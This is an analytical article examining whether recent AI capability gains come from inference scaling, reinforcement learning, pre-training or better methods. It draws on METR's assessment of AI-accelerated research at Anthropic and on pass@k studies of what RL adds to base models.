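In coding, token use can also grow simply because the tasks are larger. A model has to read, write and test more on a task that takes a person eight hours than on one that takes ten minutes. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, written by Ryan Greenblatt in February 2026, therefore compares a model's cost with what a person would cost on the same task. Greenblatt counts a gain as inference scaling only if the model's cost rises as a share of the human cost. A new model that completes tasks twice as long for twice the money does not meet that test, because it has only done more work.

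Greenblatt illustrated the idea with invented data. Another 2026 article, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting...*, tested it with METR's records. For each model, the article took tasks the model had completed that were close in length to its 50% time horizon, and divided the cost of the model's tokens by the cost of the human work. This ratio was about 3% for recent models and had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

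The author then asked how fast time horizons would have grown if companies had capped spending at a fixed share of the cost of human work. With a cap of 1/32, the horizon still doubled about every three months, about as fast as with no cap. So the growth in time horizons did not depend on spending more and more on thinking per hour of human work.

Ord had concluded the opposite from a METR graph, arguing that the hourly cost of the best models was rising exponentially. His calculation divides the budget a model needs for its longest successful tasks by its 50% time horizon, which is much shorter than those tasks. GPT-5, for example, completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, while Ord's method implied a budget of more than $10 for a horizon in that range. According to the 2026 analysis, the method overstated typical costs by a factor of 9 to 64, and this error varied too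 erratically between models for the method to show a trend.

The newer analysis also has weaknesses. It mainly counts successful attempts, and the long tasks that models succeed on may be the cheap ones. However, adding the failures did not produce an upward trend. The analysis also measures money rather than computation, so if the price of computation falls, a model can use more of it for each hour of human work while its cost stays the same fraction of the human cost.

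Even so, this makes it hard to explain the coding gains by longer thinking alone. The models had to become able to work usefully for hours. RL on long software tasks is a plausible cause, but the cost data can't distinguish its effect from that of better pre-training. Mathematics may be different. Greenblatt suspects that some of the key advances behind the 2025 Olympiad gold medals came from using much more inference compute relative to the human cost.

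### How far RL can take one base model

OpenAI's graphs show scores still rising steadily when training stopped. Khatri and colleagues ran RL for long enough to see where such a rise ends. Their full formula for a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems is

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ)

where C is RL compute and R₀ the pass rate before RL. A is the ceiling, which the model approaches but never exceeds, however long RL continues. C_mid is the midpoint, where the model has made half of its total gain, and B is the steepness, which determines how quickly it passes from slow early progress to the ceiling.

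Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and has a steepness of 2, which is close to the value for the study's best recipe. It scores 20.4% at a tenth of the midpoint compute, 40% at the midpoint, and 52% at twice the midpoint. At ten times the midpoint it scores 59.6%, and even a thousandfold increase in RL compute after that could add only 0.4 points.

The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 processor-hours of RL on a model with 8 billion parameters, and the curve closely predicted results over the next 50,000. Three repeats of a smaller run gave ceilings within about 2 points of one another.

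Khatri and colleagues also raised the ceiling by changing RL itself, so it is not a fixed property of the base model. This weakens the support for the view that pre-training sets the level. In one experiment, doing the arithmetic in the model's last layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Extending the limit on answer length from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but led to a higher ceiling. The benefit of the extra length appeared only after enough RL, which is further evidence that RL and longer thinking work together.

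The base model also mattered. The researchers repeated the run on Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters. Scout had a much higher performance ceiling and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. The two models differ in design and training data as well as size, so this is not a clean test of pre-training, but it does show how much extra RL compute it can take to make up for a weaker base model.

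The steepness of the curve is another reason to be careful with Ord's exchange rate. If OpenAI's curve from o1 to o3 begins at zero and has a ceiling of 100%, its steepness is only about 0.33. A curve that shallow rises over many tenfold increases in compute, while a single run in Khatri and colleagues' study made nearly all its progress within about two. This may be because OpenAI's line joins several shorter curves, each with new problems, better methods or a higher limit on length. Steepness also varies with the method. Epoch AI notes that the study's best recipe had more than twice the slope of the algorithm DeepSeek used, though at much lower compute than o1 or o3.

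### Holding pre-training fixed

If later training produced most of the gains, scores should rise over time even among models with the same amount of pre-training. Zhang and colleagues tested this with about 7,000 downloadable models released between 2022 and 2026. At each level of pre-training compute, they estimated a capability boundary, the score that only the best 2% of finished models exceed. For models pre-trained with 10²⁴ operations, for example, the boundary was 54% on MATH level 5 and 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

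One study divided the models on a public leaderboard into four periods, the last ending in March 2025. It fitted a score boundary that 2% of models should exceed to one period, then checked it against the next. If later training had improved, many more than 2% of the newer models would have exceeded the old boundary. On four of the six tests, the share stayed within 2 percentage points of the 2% target. Those four covered general knowledge, graduate-level science and two kinds of reasoning. The boundary kept rising on MATH level 5 and moved somewhat on IFEval.

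Later training helped with more than mathematics. Ord found that the reasoning version of Claude gained 24 points on the hardest questions in GPQA, even though GPQA is among the four stable tests. The difference probably arises because the leaderboard scores those four tests by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the listed answers, which gives the model no opportunity to write out its reasoning. On MATH and IFEval, the model writes an answer in full. The stable boundaries therefore suggest that, without thinking time, later training has not greatly raised what a given pre-training budget can achieve, as Ord's account would predict.

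RL does not explain all of the rise in mathematics, however. The researchers found the clearest break between models from July to September 2024 and earlier ones. At that time, no model trained for long reasoning was available to download. In a summary for the ICML conference, Zhang and colleagues attribute the rising boundary to better training methods in general. These could include more mathematical text in pre-training, because the study holds the amount of pre-training compute fixed but not the content. Contamination, where test questions leak into the training data, could also have raised scores, but the researchers found no clear evidence of it in leading models' results on the 2025 AIME.

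Bansal and colleagues reached 18% on grade-school problems by using RL alone on a lightly pre-trained model, which suggests that a little pre-training is enough for some multi-step reasoning. The result provides little evidence about competition problems, where weak base models rarely produce a correct answer for RL to reward.

### Growth that could happen only once

RL initially used little compute, which helps explain why progress could be so fast after o1 and why further progress might have to come from another source. Suppose pre-training uses 100 units of compute and RL uses 3.75, the share Khatri and colleagues give for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The table shows what happens if a laboratory keeps the same pre-training run and increases only RL.

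| RL compute | Increase in RL | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75 | – | 103.75 | – |
| 37.5 | 10-fold | 137.5 | 1.3-fold |
| 100 | 27-fold | 200 | 1.9-fold |
| 1,000 | 267-fold | 1,100 | 10.6-fold |

The 27-fold increase in RL compute that brings it level with pre-training slightly less than doubles total training compute. On Ord's exchange rate, that increase raises scores about as much as a fivefold increase in thinking, or by more than 20 points in the middle of the AIME's range. The next tenfold increase in RL compute raises scores by less, but multiplies total training compute by 5.5.

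Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* (May 2025) works out what this means for the pace of progress. RL compute had grown tenfold in the few months between o1 and o3. If it kept growing tenfold every three to five months, a 27-fold increase would take four to seven months. Once RL is a large part of the budget, it can grow only as fast as the whole budget, about fourfold a year by the paper's estimate. The same increase would then take about two years and five months.

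The size of the one-off gain depends on RL's starting share, which is uncertain. The earlier outside estimate that You used put RL for DeepSeek-R1 at about 20% of its pre-training compute, which would leave room for only a fivefold increase before RL matched pre-training. DeepSeek's own later figures support a lower share. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used less than 1%, which would leave room for more than a hundredfold increase, but Nvidia first trained it on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. A model trained on another model's worked solutions may need much less RL of its own, so Llama-Nemotron's share is a poor guide to what the first reasoning models required.

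According to You, growth might also stop before compute runs out, because RL needs a large supply of varied problems that are difficult but not impossible for the model, and these are hard to find or write. The experiments needed to choose problems and rewards may also cost far more than the final run. But You acknowledged that most of the progress so far might have come from better data and algorithms, in which case progress could continue after the growth in RL compute slowed.

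By November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to spending as much on RL as on pre-training. Ord expected another 10- or 100-fold increase in RL to bring perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning, after which growth would no longer be cheap. Progress did not slow in the following year. METR's time horizons kept growing quickly, and the most famous mathematical results came in the same period.

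This doesn't refute the one-off argument, which is only about the cost of RL compute. OpenAI's pre-training loss began to fall quickly in 2026, so better base models may have become the main source of progress as RL became expensive. Labs may instead have learned to get more from the same amount of RL. The leading American companies have not published the RL budgets that would show which of these happened.

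## The case that better methods did more than bigger budgets

Laboratories can get more from the same amount of compute by finding better model designs, training techniques and data. Kaplan thinks this kind of progress has dominated recent gains, and a figure Anthropic published in December 2026 makes that claim easier to judge. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that set new benchmark records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said some of the models were well below that level.

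That is surprisingly little computation. Epoch AI estimates that pre-training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so most of the 2026 Claude models used less than five times as much. Epoch AI also estimates that training compute in general grows fourfold a year. At that rate, training runs starting from GPT-4's level would have reached about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations after three years.

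However, "most" allows for a few much larger runs, and a small model can benefit from the compute used for a large one by learning from its output, which is called distillation. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) noticed that ability scores for Anthropic's Opus models had recently risen by about 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for its larger Mythos models, and suggested that distillation from Mythos partly explained this. If so, the compute used for Mythos contributed to Opus but isn't counted in Opus's total.

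### Estimating algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same ability because methods or data have improved. To estimate it, researchers need a scale of ability that covers many years, but individual tests cover too narrow a range of ability. A test hard enough to distinguish the models of 2026 would have been impossible for those of 2023.

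Ho and colleagues addressed this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the method behind Epoch AI's index, ECI. They put the ability of models and the difficulty of tests on one scale, using a formula of the form

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

where s measures how sharply a test separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its ability. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models took both tests.

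With such a scale, we can compare how much compute equally able models from different years took. If one model took 6 × 10²⁴ operations and an equally able model a year later took 10²⁴, efficiency rose sixfold. That is about the yearly rate Ho and colleagues found. An earlier study, also led by Ho, estimated a rate of about threefold a year, but it covered 2012 to 2023 and concentrated on pre-training.

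*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher range, 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. It draws a line through the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute so far. The result therefore depends heavily on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, that used so much compute for their ability that later models could easily be more efficient. The range also describes how fast other developers catch up with a level that someone has already reached, which is easier than reaching it first because they can copy published methods and use distillation. The sixfold estimate is probably a better guide to progress at the frontier.

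Researchers combine methods and budgets in a quantity called effective compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, defines it as training compute multiplied by the "compute multipliers" from better methods. Suppose a laboratory used 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model in 2023 and 10²⁶ to train another in 2026, a fivefold increase. If methods improved sixfold a year, they became 216 times as efficient over three years (6³), and effective compute rose 1,080-fold. Ability tends to rise with the logarithm of compute, so it makes sense to divide the credit on a logarithmic scale, which attributes 77% of the growth to methods (log 216 ÷ log 1,080).

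The table repeats this calculation with the older rate of threefold a year and with training runs that grew fourfold a year, or 64-fold in three years.

| Growth in training compute over three years | Share due to methods, at threefold a year | Share due to methods, at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 67% | 77% |
| 64-fold | 44% | 56% |

If Anthropic's training runs grew as little as its figure suggests, Kaplan's claim holds at either rate of progress. For a laboratory whose runs grew fourfold a year, though, better methods and bigger budgets mattered about equally.

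More basically, these estimates credit methods with every gain that the training compute they count doesn't explain. That can include gains from longer answers, and from RL if a study counts only pre-training compute. For example, Anthropic's ability score rose by about ten points between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet with hardly any change in pre-training loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that Claude 3.6 Sonnet accounted for only three of those points. The other seven came with 3.7, the first of the three models with a thinking mode. Someone could describe that gain as a better method, more RL or more inference compute, and Anthropic has not published the RL budgets that would help to decide between them. The case for better methods therefore partly overlaps with the case for RL.

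### Methods that work better in larger runs

Some methods help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for the mixture-of-experts design. Suppose using this design is equivalent to having 1.1 times as much compute in a run of 10²⁰ operations, but 4 times as much in a run of 10²⁵. The effective compute is then as follows.

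| | Run of 10²⁰ operations | Run of 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Old design | 10²⁰ | 10²⁵ |
| Mixture of experts | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 4 × 10²⁵ |

A lab that makes both changes increases its effective compute 400,000-fold, but how much of this it credits to the new design depends on which change comes first. If it adopts the design and then enlarges the run, the design contributes a factor of 1.1 and the larger budget a factor of about 364,000. If it enlarges the run first, the budget contributes a factor of 100,000 and the design a factor of 4. Both accounts are correct, so whether methods or budgets did more has no single answer here.

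This is also a form of compounding. In base-10 logarithms, the new design alone adds 0.04, the larger run alone adds 5, and the two together add 5.60. The extra 0.56 is the same kind of interaction as the constant c in the formula for pre-training and RL, except that one input here is a method.

RL may also be a method whose benefit depends on scale. In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, RL added more points to models with more pre-training. That is scale-dependence if RL counts as a new method, and compounding if it counts as a second stage of training. Either description should specify how gains are measured, because the chess effect did not show up in log-odds.

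The benefits of some methods do depend on scale. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM in 2017 and 2018. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which draws on research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, notes that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the training run. In 2022, developers also corrected how they divided compute between parameters and training data. The article suggests they took years to find the mistake partly because it made little difference until training runs became very large.

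How much this distorts an estimate of algorithmic efficiency depends on how the company makes it. Davidson imagines a company that trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026, using better methods. There are two ways to measure the improvement:

- The company can estimate how much compute the 2025 methods would have needed to match the new model. If the answer is 10²⁶, efficiency rose by a factor of about 3.3.
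- It can apply the 2026 methods to a run of the old size, 10²⁵ operations, and estimate what the 2025 methods would have needed to match that smaller model. If the answer is 2.5 × 10²⁵, efficiency rose by a factor of 2.5.

The first figure is higher because it includes the benefit of using the new methods in a larger run. Davidson guesses that companies use the first approach but repeat it every few months, when training runs have grown only slightly, which would keep the error small. Comparisons between models several years apart could overstate the gain from methods by much more, because some of that gain would not have appeared without larger budgets.

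Larger budgets also help laboratories find better methods, because researchers have to train models to test their ideas. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built a model in which spending on compute leads to algorithmic progress. Since time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they derived that the growth of time horizons must be proportional to the growth of compute. Anthropic's figure of 10²⁶ covers the training of individual models, not the experiments that led to them, and McCandlish agrees that compute is still an important foundation for research. So the evidence favours better methods over larger training runs, but not necessarily over larger total spending on compute.

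### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI models now do a growing share of the research that produces better methods. McCandlish expects this to speed up progress even if training runs don't become much larger. METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out whether this speedup had already begun, for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's study of Anthropic. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, holding about fifteen interviews and reviewing internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Anthropic could redact anything not public, and it removed most of the evidence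 METR had found most informative.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025, but it was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster.

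The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of ECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. To detect an acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to the scores over time and divides the later slope by the earlier one. METR put this ratio at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

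When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models might have been too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The lower ratio could also mean that progress accelerated mostly at Anthropic, perhaps because of something that changed only there.

One such change was Mythos, a more capable family of models that Anthropic introduced in April 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the scores of public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. The scores of unreleased models rule that out, because they kept rising quickly after the jump. dprkay tried fitting a jump at Mythos followed by a steeper slope. This also matched the scores well, with the later slope only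 1.6 to 1.7 times the earlier one.

If Mythos was simply a much larger model, part of the apparent acceleration was a one-off gain from scale. That seems to conflict with METR's finding about training compute, but dprkay suggests both could be true if Mythos was on the usual trend for training compute and the Opus models released around the same time were well below it.

### What a doubled rate requires

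METR's estimate implies that methods were improving much more than twice as fast as before. If the pace of progress doubles while training compute grows no faster, better methods must account for the whole increase. Cotra estimates that compute multipliers would need to grow about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before.

In the earlier figures, compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve sixfold, so effective compute grows 24-fold. Doubling that pace on a logarithmic scale would mean 576-fold growth a year (24²). If compute still grew only fourfold, methods would have to improve 144-fold.

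That is hard to believe, since the rumoured efficiency gains at AI companies that Davidson mentions are only tenfold a year. Anthropic's compute may have grown more slowly than fourfold a year, but then methods would have had to improve even more, by 72-fold if compute only doubled. Either Anthropic's methods improved extraordinarily fast, or its scores rose partly for reasons that total compute doesn't capture, such as moving compute from pre-training to RL or training the models on tasks closer to those in the benchmarks.

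Cotra also calculated how much faster researchers would have to work. In a simple model where labour and experimental compute matter equally,

research output = √(labour × experimental compute)

Doubling output without more compute therefore takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research moves faster, so Cotra's best guess for the current increase in labour is about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speed-up at about twelvefold. The agreement weakly supports METR's reading, because Cotra's guess is very uncertain and people may overestimate how much a tool helps them.

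Data from OpenAI seem to count against METR's reading. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's researchers increased their use of AI coding tools roughly tenfold between July and November, and that code per contributor also rose sharply. But the number of experiments per researcher hardly increased. OpenAI's models were not far behind Anthropic's, so OpenAI should have seen a similar increase in research output. However, OpenAI has a limited number of processors to run experiments on. If AI helps researchers choose better experiments, they could make faster progress without running more of them.

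METR found that AI still could not independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers reported "signs of life". The effect METR describes comes mainly from people working faster with AI.

### One acceleration at each company?

nostalgebraist's simpler explanation, that large-scale RL reached Anthropic later than OpenAI, rests on how ECI scores changed at each company. Nearly all of the industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed none until late 2025, when they sped up by a similar factor. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either change, so after its own acceleration it was again the faster of the two and caught up.

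AI coding tools weren't good enough in 2024 for anyone to think they caused OpenAI's acceleration. Nostalgebraist asks why a similar acceleration at Anthropic a year later, if it happened, should have a different cause. If AI-assisted research had added a second acceleration to the one from RL, the industry's best score should now be rising about four times as fast as it did before 2024, but it isn't.

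Public scores support that last point. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose from 155.1 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. That is about 15 points a year, the same as the average pace Epoch AI had reported since April 2024. Each score is uncertain by two or three points, which could hide a moderate acceleration but probably not a doubling of the pace.

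Further evidence links the 2024 acceleration to RL. Epoch AI looked for the acceleration on four measures of ability and found it on three. The exception was based on WeirdML, a set of programming tasks in which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. RL had not focused on such tasks. A general improvement in methods should have helped there too, so the acceleration probably came from something more specific. Epoch AI cautions that RL, longer answers and written reasoning all became common within a few months of each other.

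Anthropic's dates fit nostalgebraist's argument less well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a thinking mode in February 2025, about eight months before the acceleration that METR measured. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's score rose by 10 points, or about 15 points a year, and METR's ratio implies a similar rate for the whole period before the acceleration. So Anthropic's first reasoning model did not visibly change its trend. The argument holds only if the acceleration came from much larger RL rather than from the introduction of reasoning. That is possible, since Amodei wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on RL.

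METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster, but that doesn't rule out this explanation. While RL is still a small share of the budget, RL compute can grow many times over while total training compute stays close to its old trend.

A better reply is that the two accounts may describe different parts of the same year. Cotra reads METR's report as saying that progress first sped up for a mixture of reasons and now stays fast mostly because of AI's help. An early version of Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) gave RL as an example of something that had sped up progress without more research effort. The final version refers only to non-AI factors, whose details Anthropic had redacted. Among the eleven people METR quoted, one Anthropic researcher also favoured a redacted non-AI factor as the explanation, and dprkay counted two others who mentioned hiring.

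This account is plausible, but it makes the public scores weaker evidence of AI's role. If RL, hiring or something else caused the first part of the acceleration, the 1.9 ratio includes those effects. The 80% share then depends on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

The cause of the faster progress matters for Anthropic's own safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". To meet it, progress must reach twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, but the second condition is not met if larger RL caused most of the doubling.

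### Data that would separate the two explanations

The most useful figure would be Anthropic's RL compute for each model since 2024, separate from pre-training. If it rose steeply in late 2025 and then grew only as fast as total compute, nostalgebraist's explanation would become much more likely. If it had grown steadily since early 2025, a late arrival of large-scale RL could not explain the acceleration. RL's share of compute also limits how long such a boost can last, and dprkay thinks the share is now so high that it may be impossible to double again.

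Anthropic could also train two copies of one base model, one with its RL methods from early 2025 and the other with those from late 2026, using the same amount of RL compute and the same limit on answer length. The difference in scores would show how much the methods had improved. Repeating the comparison with the larger amounts of RL compute used in 2026 would show how much the extra compute added. Anthropic would still need records of who or what contributed to each improvement to tell whether people or AI had found the better methods.

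OpenAI is a useful comparison because it began large-scale RL earlier. Its scores should accelerate a second time as its researchers come to rely on comparable tools if AI assistance is now the main cause of faster progress, but not necessarily if Anthropic was only catching up on RL. METR found no new break in ECI in 2026 to match the faster fall in OpenAI's pre-training loss, which slightly favours nostalgebraist. But OpenAI's use of coding tools rose most steeply after July, and research improvements take months to reach a finished model, so a second acceleration may not be visible yet.

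Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs and how they allocate compute. To help answer this question, the compute figures would need to separate pre-training from RL. Mowshowitz notes that METR's staff had access to information on training compute for each, so they may already know whether Anthropic's RL grew unusually fast in late 2025.

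## Does reinforcement learning add ability or bring out what is already there?

Anthropic's RL budgets, even if published, would not be enough to determine how much further RL could improve its models, because that depends on what RL does to a model. If RL only makes solutions more likely that the base model would already find with enough attempts, pre-training limits what RL can achieve. Larger RL budgets would then stop helping once the model found those solutions every time. If RL can build new skills, larger RL budgets can keep improving the model after pre-training slows.

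The pre-training and RL explanations imply different answers to this question. The compounding explanation is consistent with either, because a better base model would either raise the limit on what RL can bring out or give RL more ability to build on.

Researchers usually study the question by comparing pass@1, which measures how reliable a model is, with pass@k for k in the hundreds or thousands, which shows how many problems it can solve at all.

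### Base models catch up after many attempts

The current dispute started with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared base models with the same models after RL. For mathematics, the researchers mainly used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. The six sets of test problems ranged from grade-school arithmetic to the 2024 AIME, and the models had up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The researchers also tested programming and problems with images.

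The RL versions solved more problems with one or a few attempts, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and usually overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the share of problems solved within 128 attempts was about 9 percentage points higher for the 32-billion-parameter base model than for its RL version. On the AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL version solved 19, all among those 23.

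An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a set on any one attempt. After RL, it solves 60% of the problems every time and the rest never. RL has raised pass@1 from 2% to 60%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would solve 99% of the problems at least once, while the RL version would still solve only 60%.

Yue and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model themselves and tested it during the run on 821 competition problems that they had held back.

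| RL steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

At 150 steps, the loss in pass@256 is only about seven problems, nearly a tie. The researchers tried five other RL algorithms, and three finished slightly above the base model. By step 450, however, the loss had grown to about 43 problems. Part of the loss occurs because RL makes a model's answers less varied. When the researchers made another RL model's sampling more random to match its base model's variety, the RL model recovered only some of the difference.

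A model of the same size trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k, so pass@k can detect new ability even at large k.

The table also shows that the cap, if there is one, was still far away. After RL, the model solved 28% of the problems on the first attempt, while the base model could solve 69% within 256 attempts. Solving all of that 69% on the first attempt would more than double the score. RL could therefore explain very large gains on benchmarks without teaching a model anything new, and the cap would matter only once RL had closed most of this gap.

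### Lucky guesses and short runs

Some successes at large k may be luck. A program that guessed AIME answers at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the models' solutions to problems solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model found at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such grade-school problems. For the AIME, the researchers first removed 12 problems that looked easy to guess. The base model had a sound solution to five of the six remaining hard problems with a clear verdict.

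Six problems is a small sample, but the programming results support the same conclusion. Base models caught up there too, and a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Guessing probably inflates some of the AIME scores, but it doesn't explain the overall pattern.

The objection that the RL runs were too short is harder to dismiss. The run in the table lasted 450 steps, whereas Microsoft AI's lasted thousands. Yue and colleagues could reply that more training lowered pass@256, but they trained on only 2,000 problems, 128 at a time, so by the end the model had practised each problem about 29 times. Between steps 150 and 450, its pass@1 rose from 26% to 43% on the training problems but only from 25% to 28% on new ones. The model was probably memorising much of what it practised, and a long run with fresh problems might not narrow its abilities in the same way.

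New strategies can also take a long time to appear. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model to shorten strings of symbols by applying one rule at a time. They had written the rules, so they could classify every step the model took. Valid shortcuts that combined several rules in one step began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and became more common than ordinary steps only at around 12,500. The base model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups in 1,024 attempts, but after RL the model reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts.

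These iterations are not comparable with steps in a large model's training. The hardest problems were also artificially hard, because the solution without shortcuts didn't fit into the 256 tokens the model could write. Still, a run of a few hundred steps would not have shown the change.

Bansal and colleagues attribute the fall in pass@32 to supervised fine-tuning. When they applied RL directly to their base model, it raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on grade-school problems. Pass@32 fell only when they fine-tuned the model before RL. Fine-tuning can't explain all of the earlier results, because the models that Yue and colleagues tested on mathematics had not been fine-tuned before RL either. The two studies may not conflict, since base models often need more than 32 attempts to catch up with RL-trained ones.

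### Learning to combine known skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) raised a different objection in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, arguing that base models already solve most problems on the usual benchmarks given enough attempts, so there is little need for RL on those problems to teach them new skills. Before any RL, for example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 96% of one set of 500 competition problems within 256 attempts.

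They therefore invented a task that no model could have seen before. It uses 25 functions with meaningless names such as "func_16", each of which changes a string of letters, for example by removing the vowels. The researchers first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict the result of each function on its own. They then trained copies of that model in different ways and tested them on nested functions, where the output of one becomes the input of the next. The nested problems used for training included none of the functions in these tests.

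| Further training | Two nested functions | Three nested functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions to two-function problems | 15% | under 3% |
| RL on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

RL taught the model to nest functions, and it could then solve problems with deeper nesting than it had practised. On problems with five functions, a model that had practised both single functions and pairs led the original model by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues had instead found that the lead shrank with more attempts, which also happened here on the easy problems with one or two functions.

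The skill also helped with a different task, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy on three-number puzzles rose from about 17% to 35%, though the model had practised nesting only on strings. The skill transferred only if the researchers had first taught the model the basic skills for the number puzzle.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL can build solutions a base model lacked by improving sub-tasks it can already do. For example, a model that gets each step of a solution right 60% of the time would solve a five-step problem in about 8% of attempts, which is often enough for RL to work. If practice on such problems raises its success on each step to 95%, its chance of solving a 20-step problem rises from about 1 in 27,000 to 36%. Even with 256 attempts, the base model would have had less than a 1% chance of solving the 20-step problem,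 although RL could be described as only strengthening steps the model already knew.

However, RL needs a few successes to start from. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL taught a model to solve chains of three to five algebra problems only if its fine-tuning had included chains of two. Without those examples, the model gained nothing from RL, even though it could do each part separately.

Qu found that RL can work with very few initial successes. Three models that had learned each operation separately solved none of 150 test problems in 64 attempts each, but RL still raised one of them, a small Gemma model, to an average of 48%. According to its training logs, the Gemma model had occasionally solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems before RL. RL built on these successes, which the test had missed.

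There is some evidence from ordinary mathematics as well. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that the model needed the answer to the first to solve the second. It reported that training on these pairs raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69%, and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 58% to 78%. These are average scores for single attempts, so the models may already have been able to solve the same chains before training, given many attempts. Training on skills separately seems much less useful. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models that had learned two mathematical skills through RL usually failed when a problem needed both.

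### From no success to mastery

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) started from problems their base model never solved. They adapted a 2010 computer game in which players design factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The model had to write each factory as a program in a language the researchers had invented. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved none of 100 test problems of one type in 128 attempts at each.

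Ordinary RL did not improve the model, because every attempt earned a reward of zero. The researchers then gave partial credit for the share of tests that a program passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, and the model still passed all the tests less than 1% of the time. When they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

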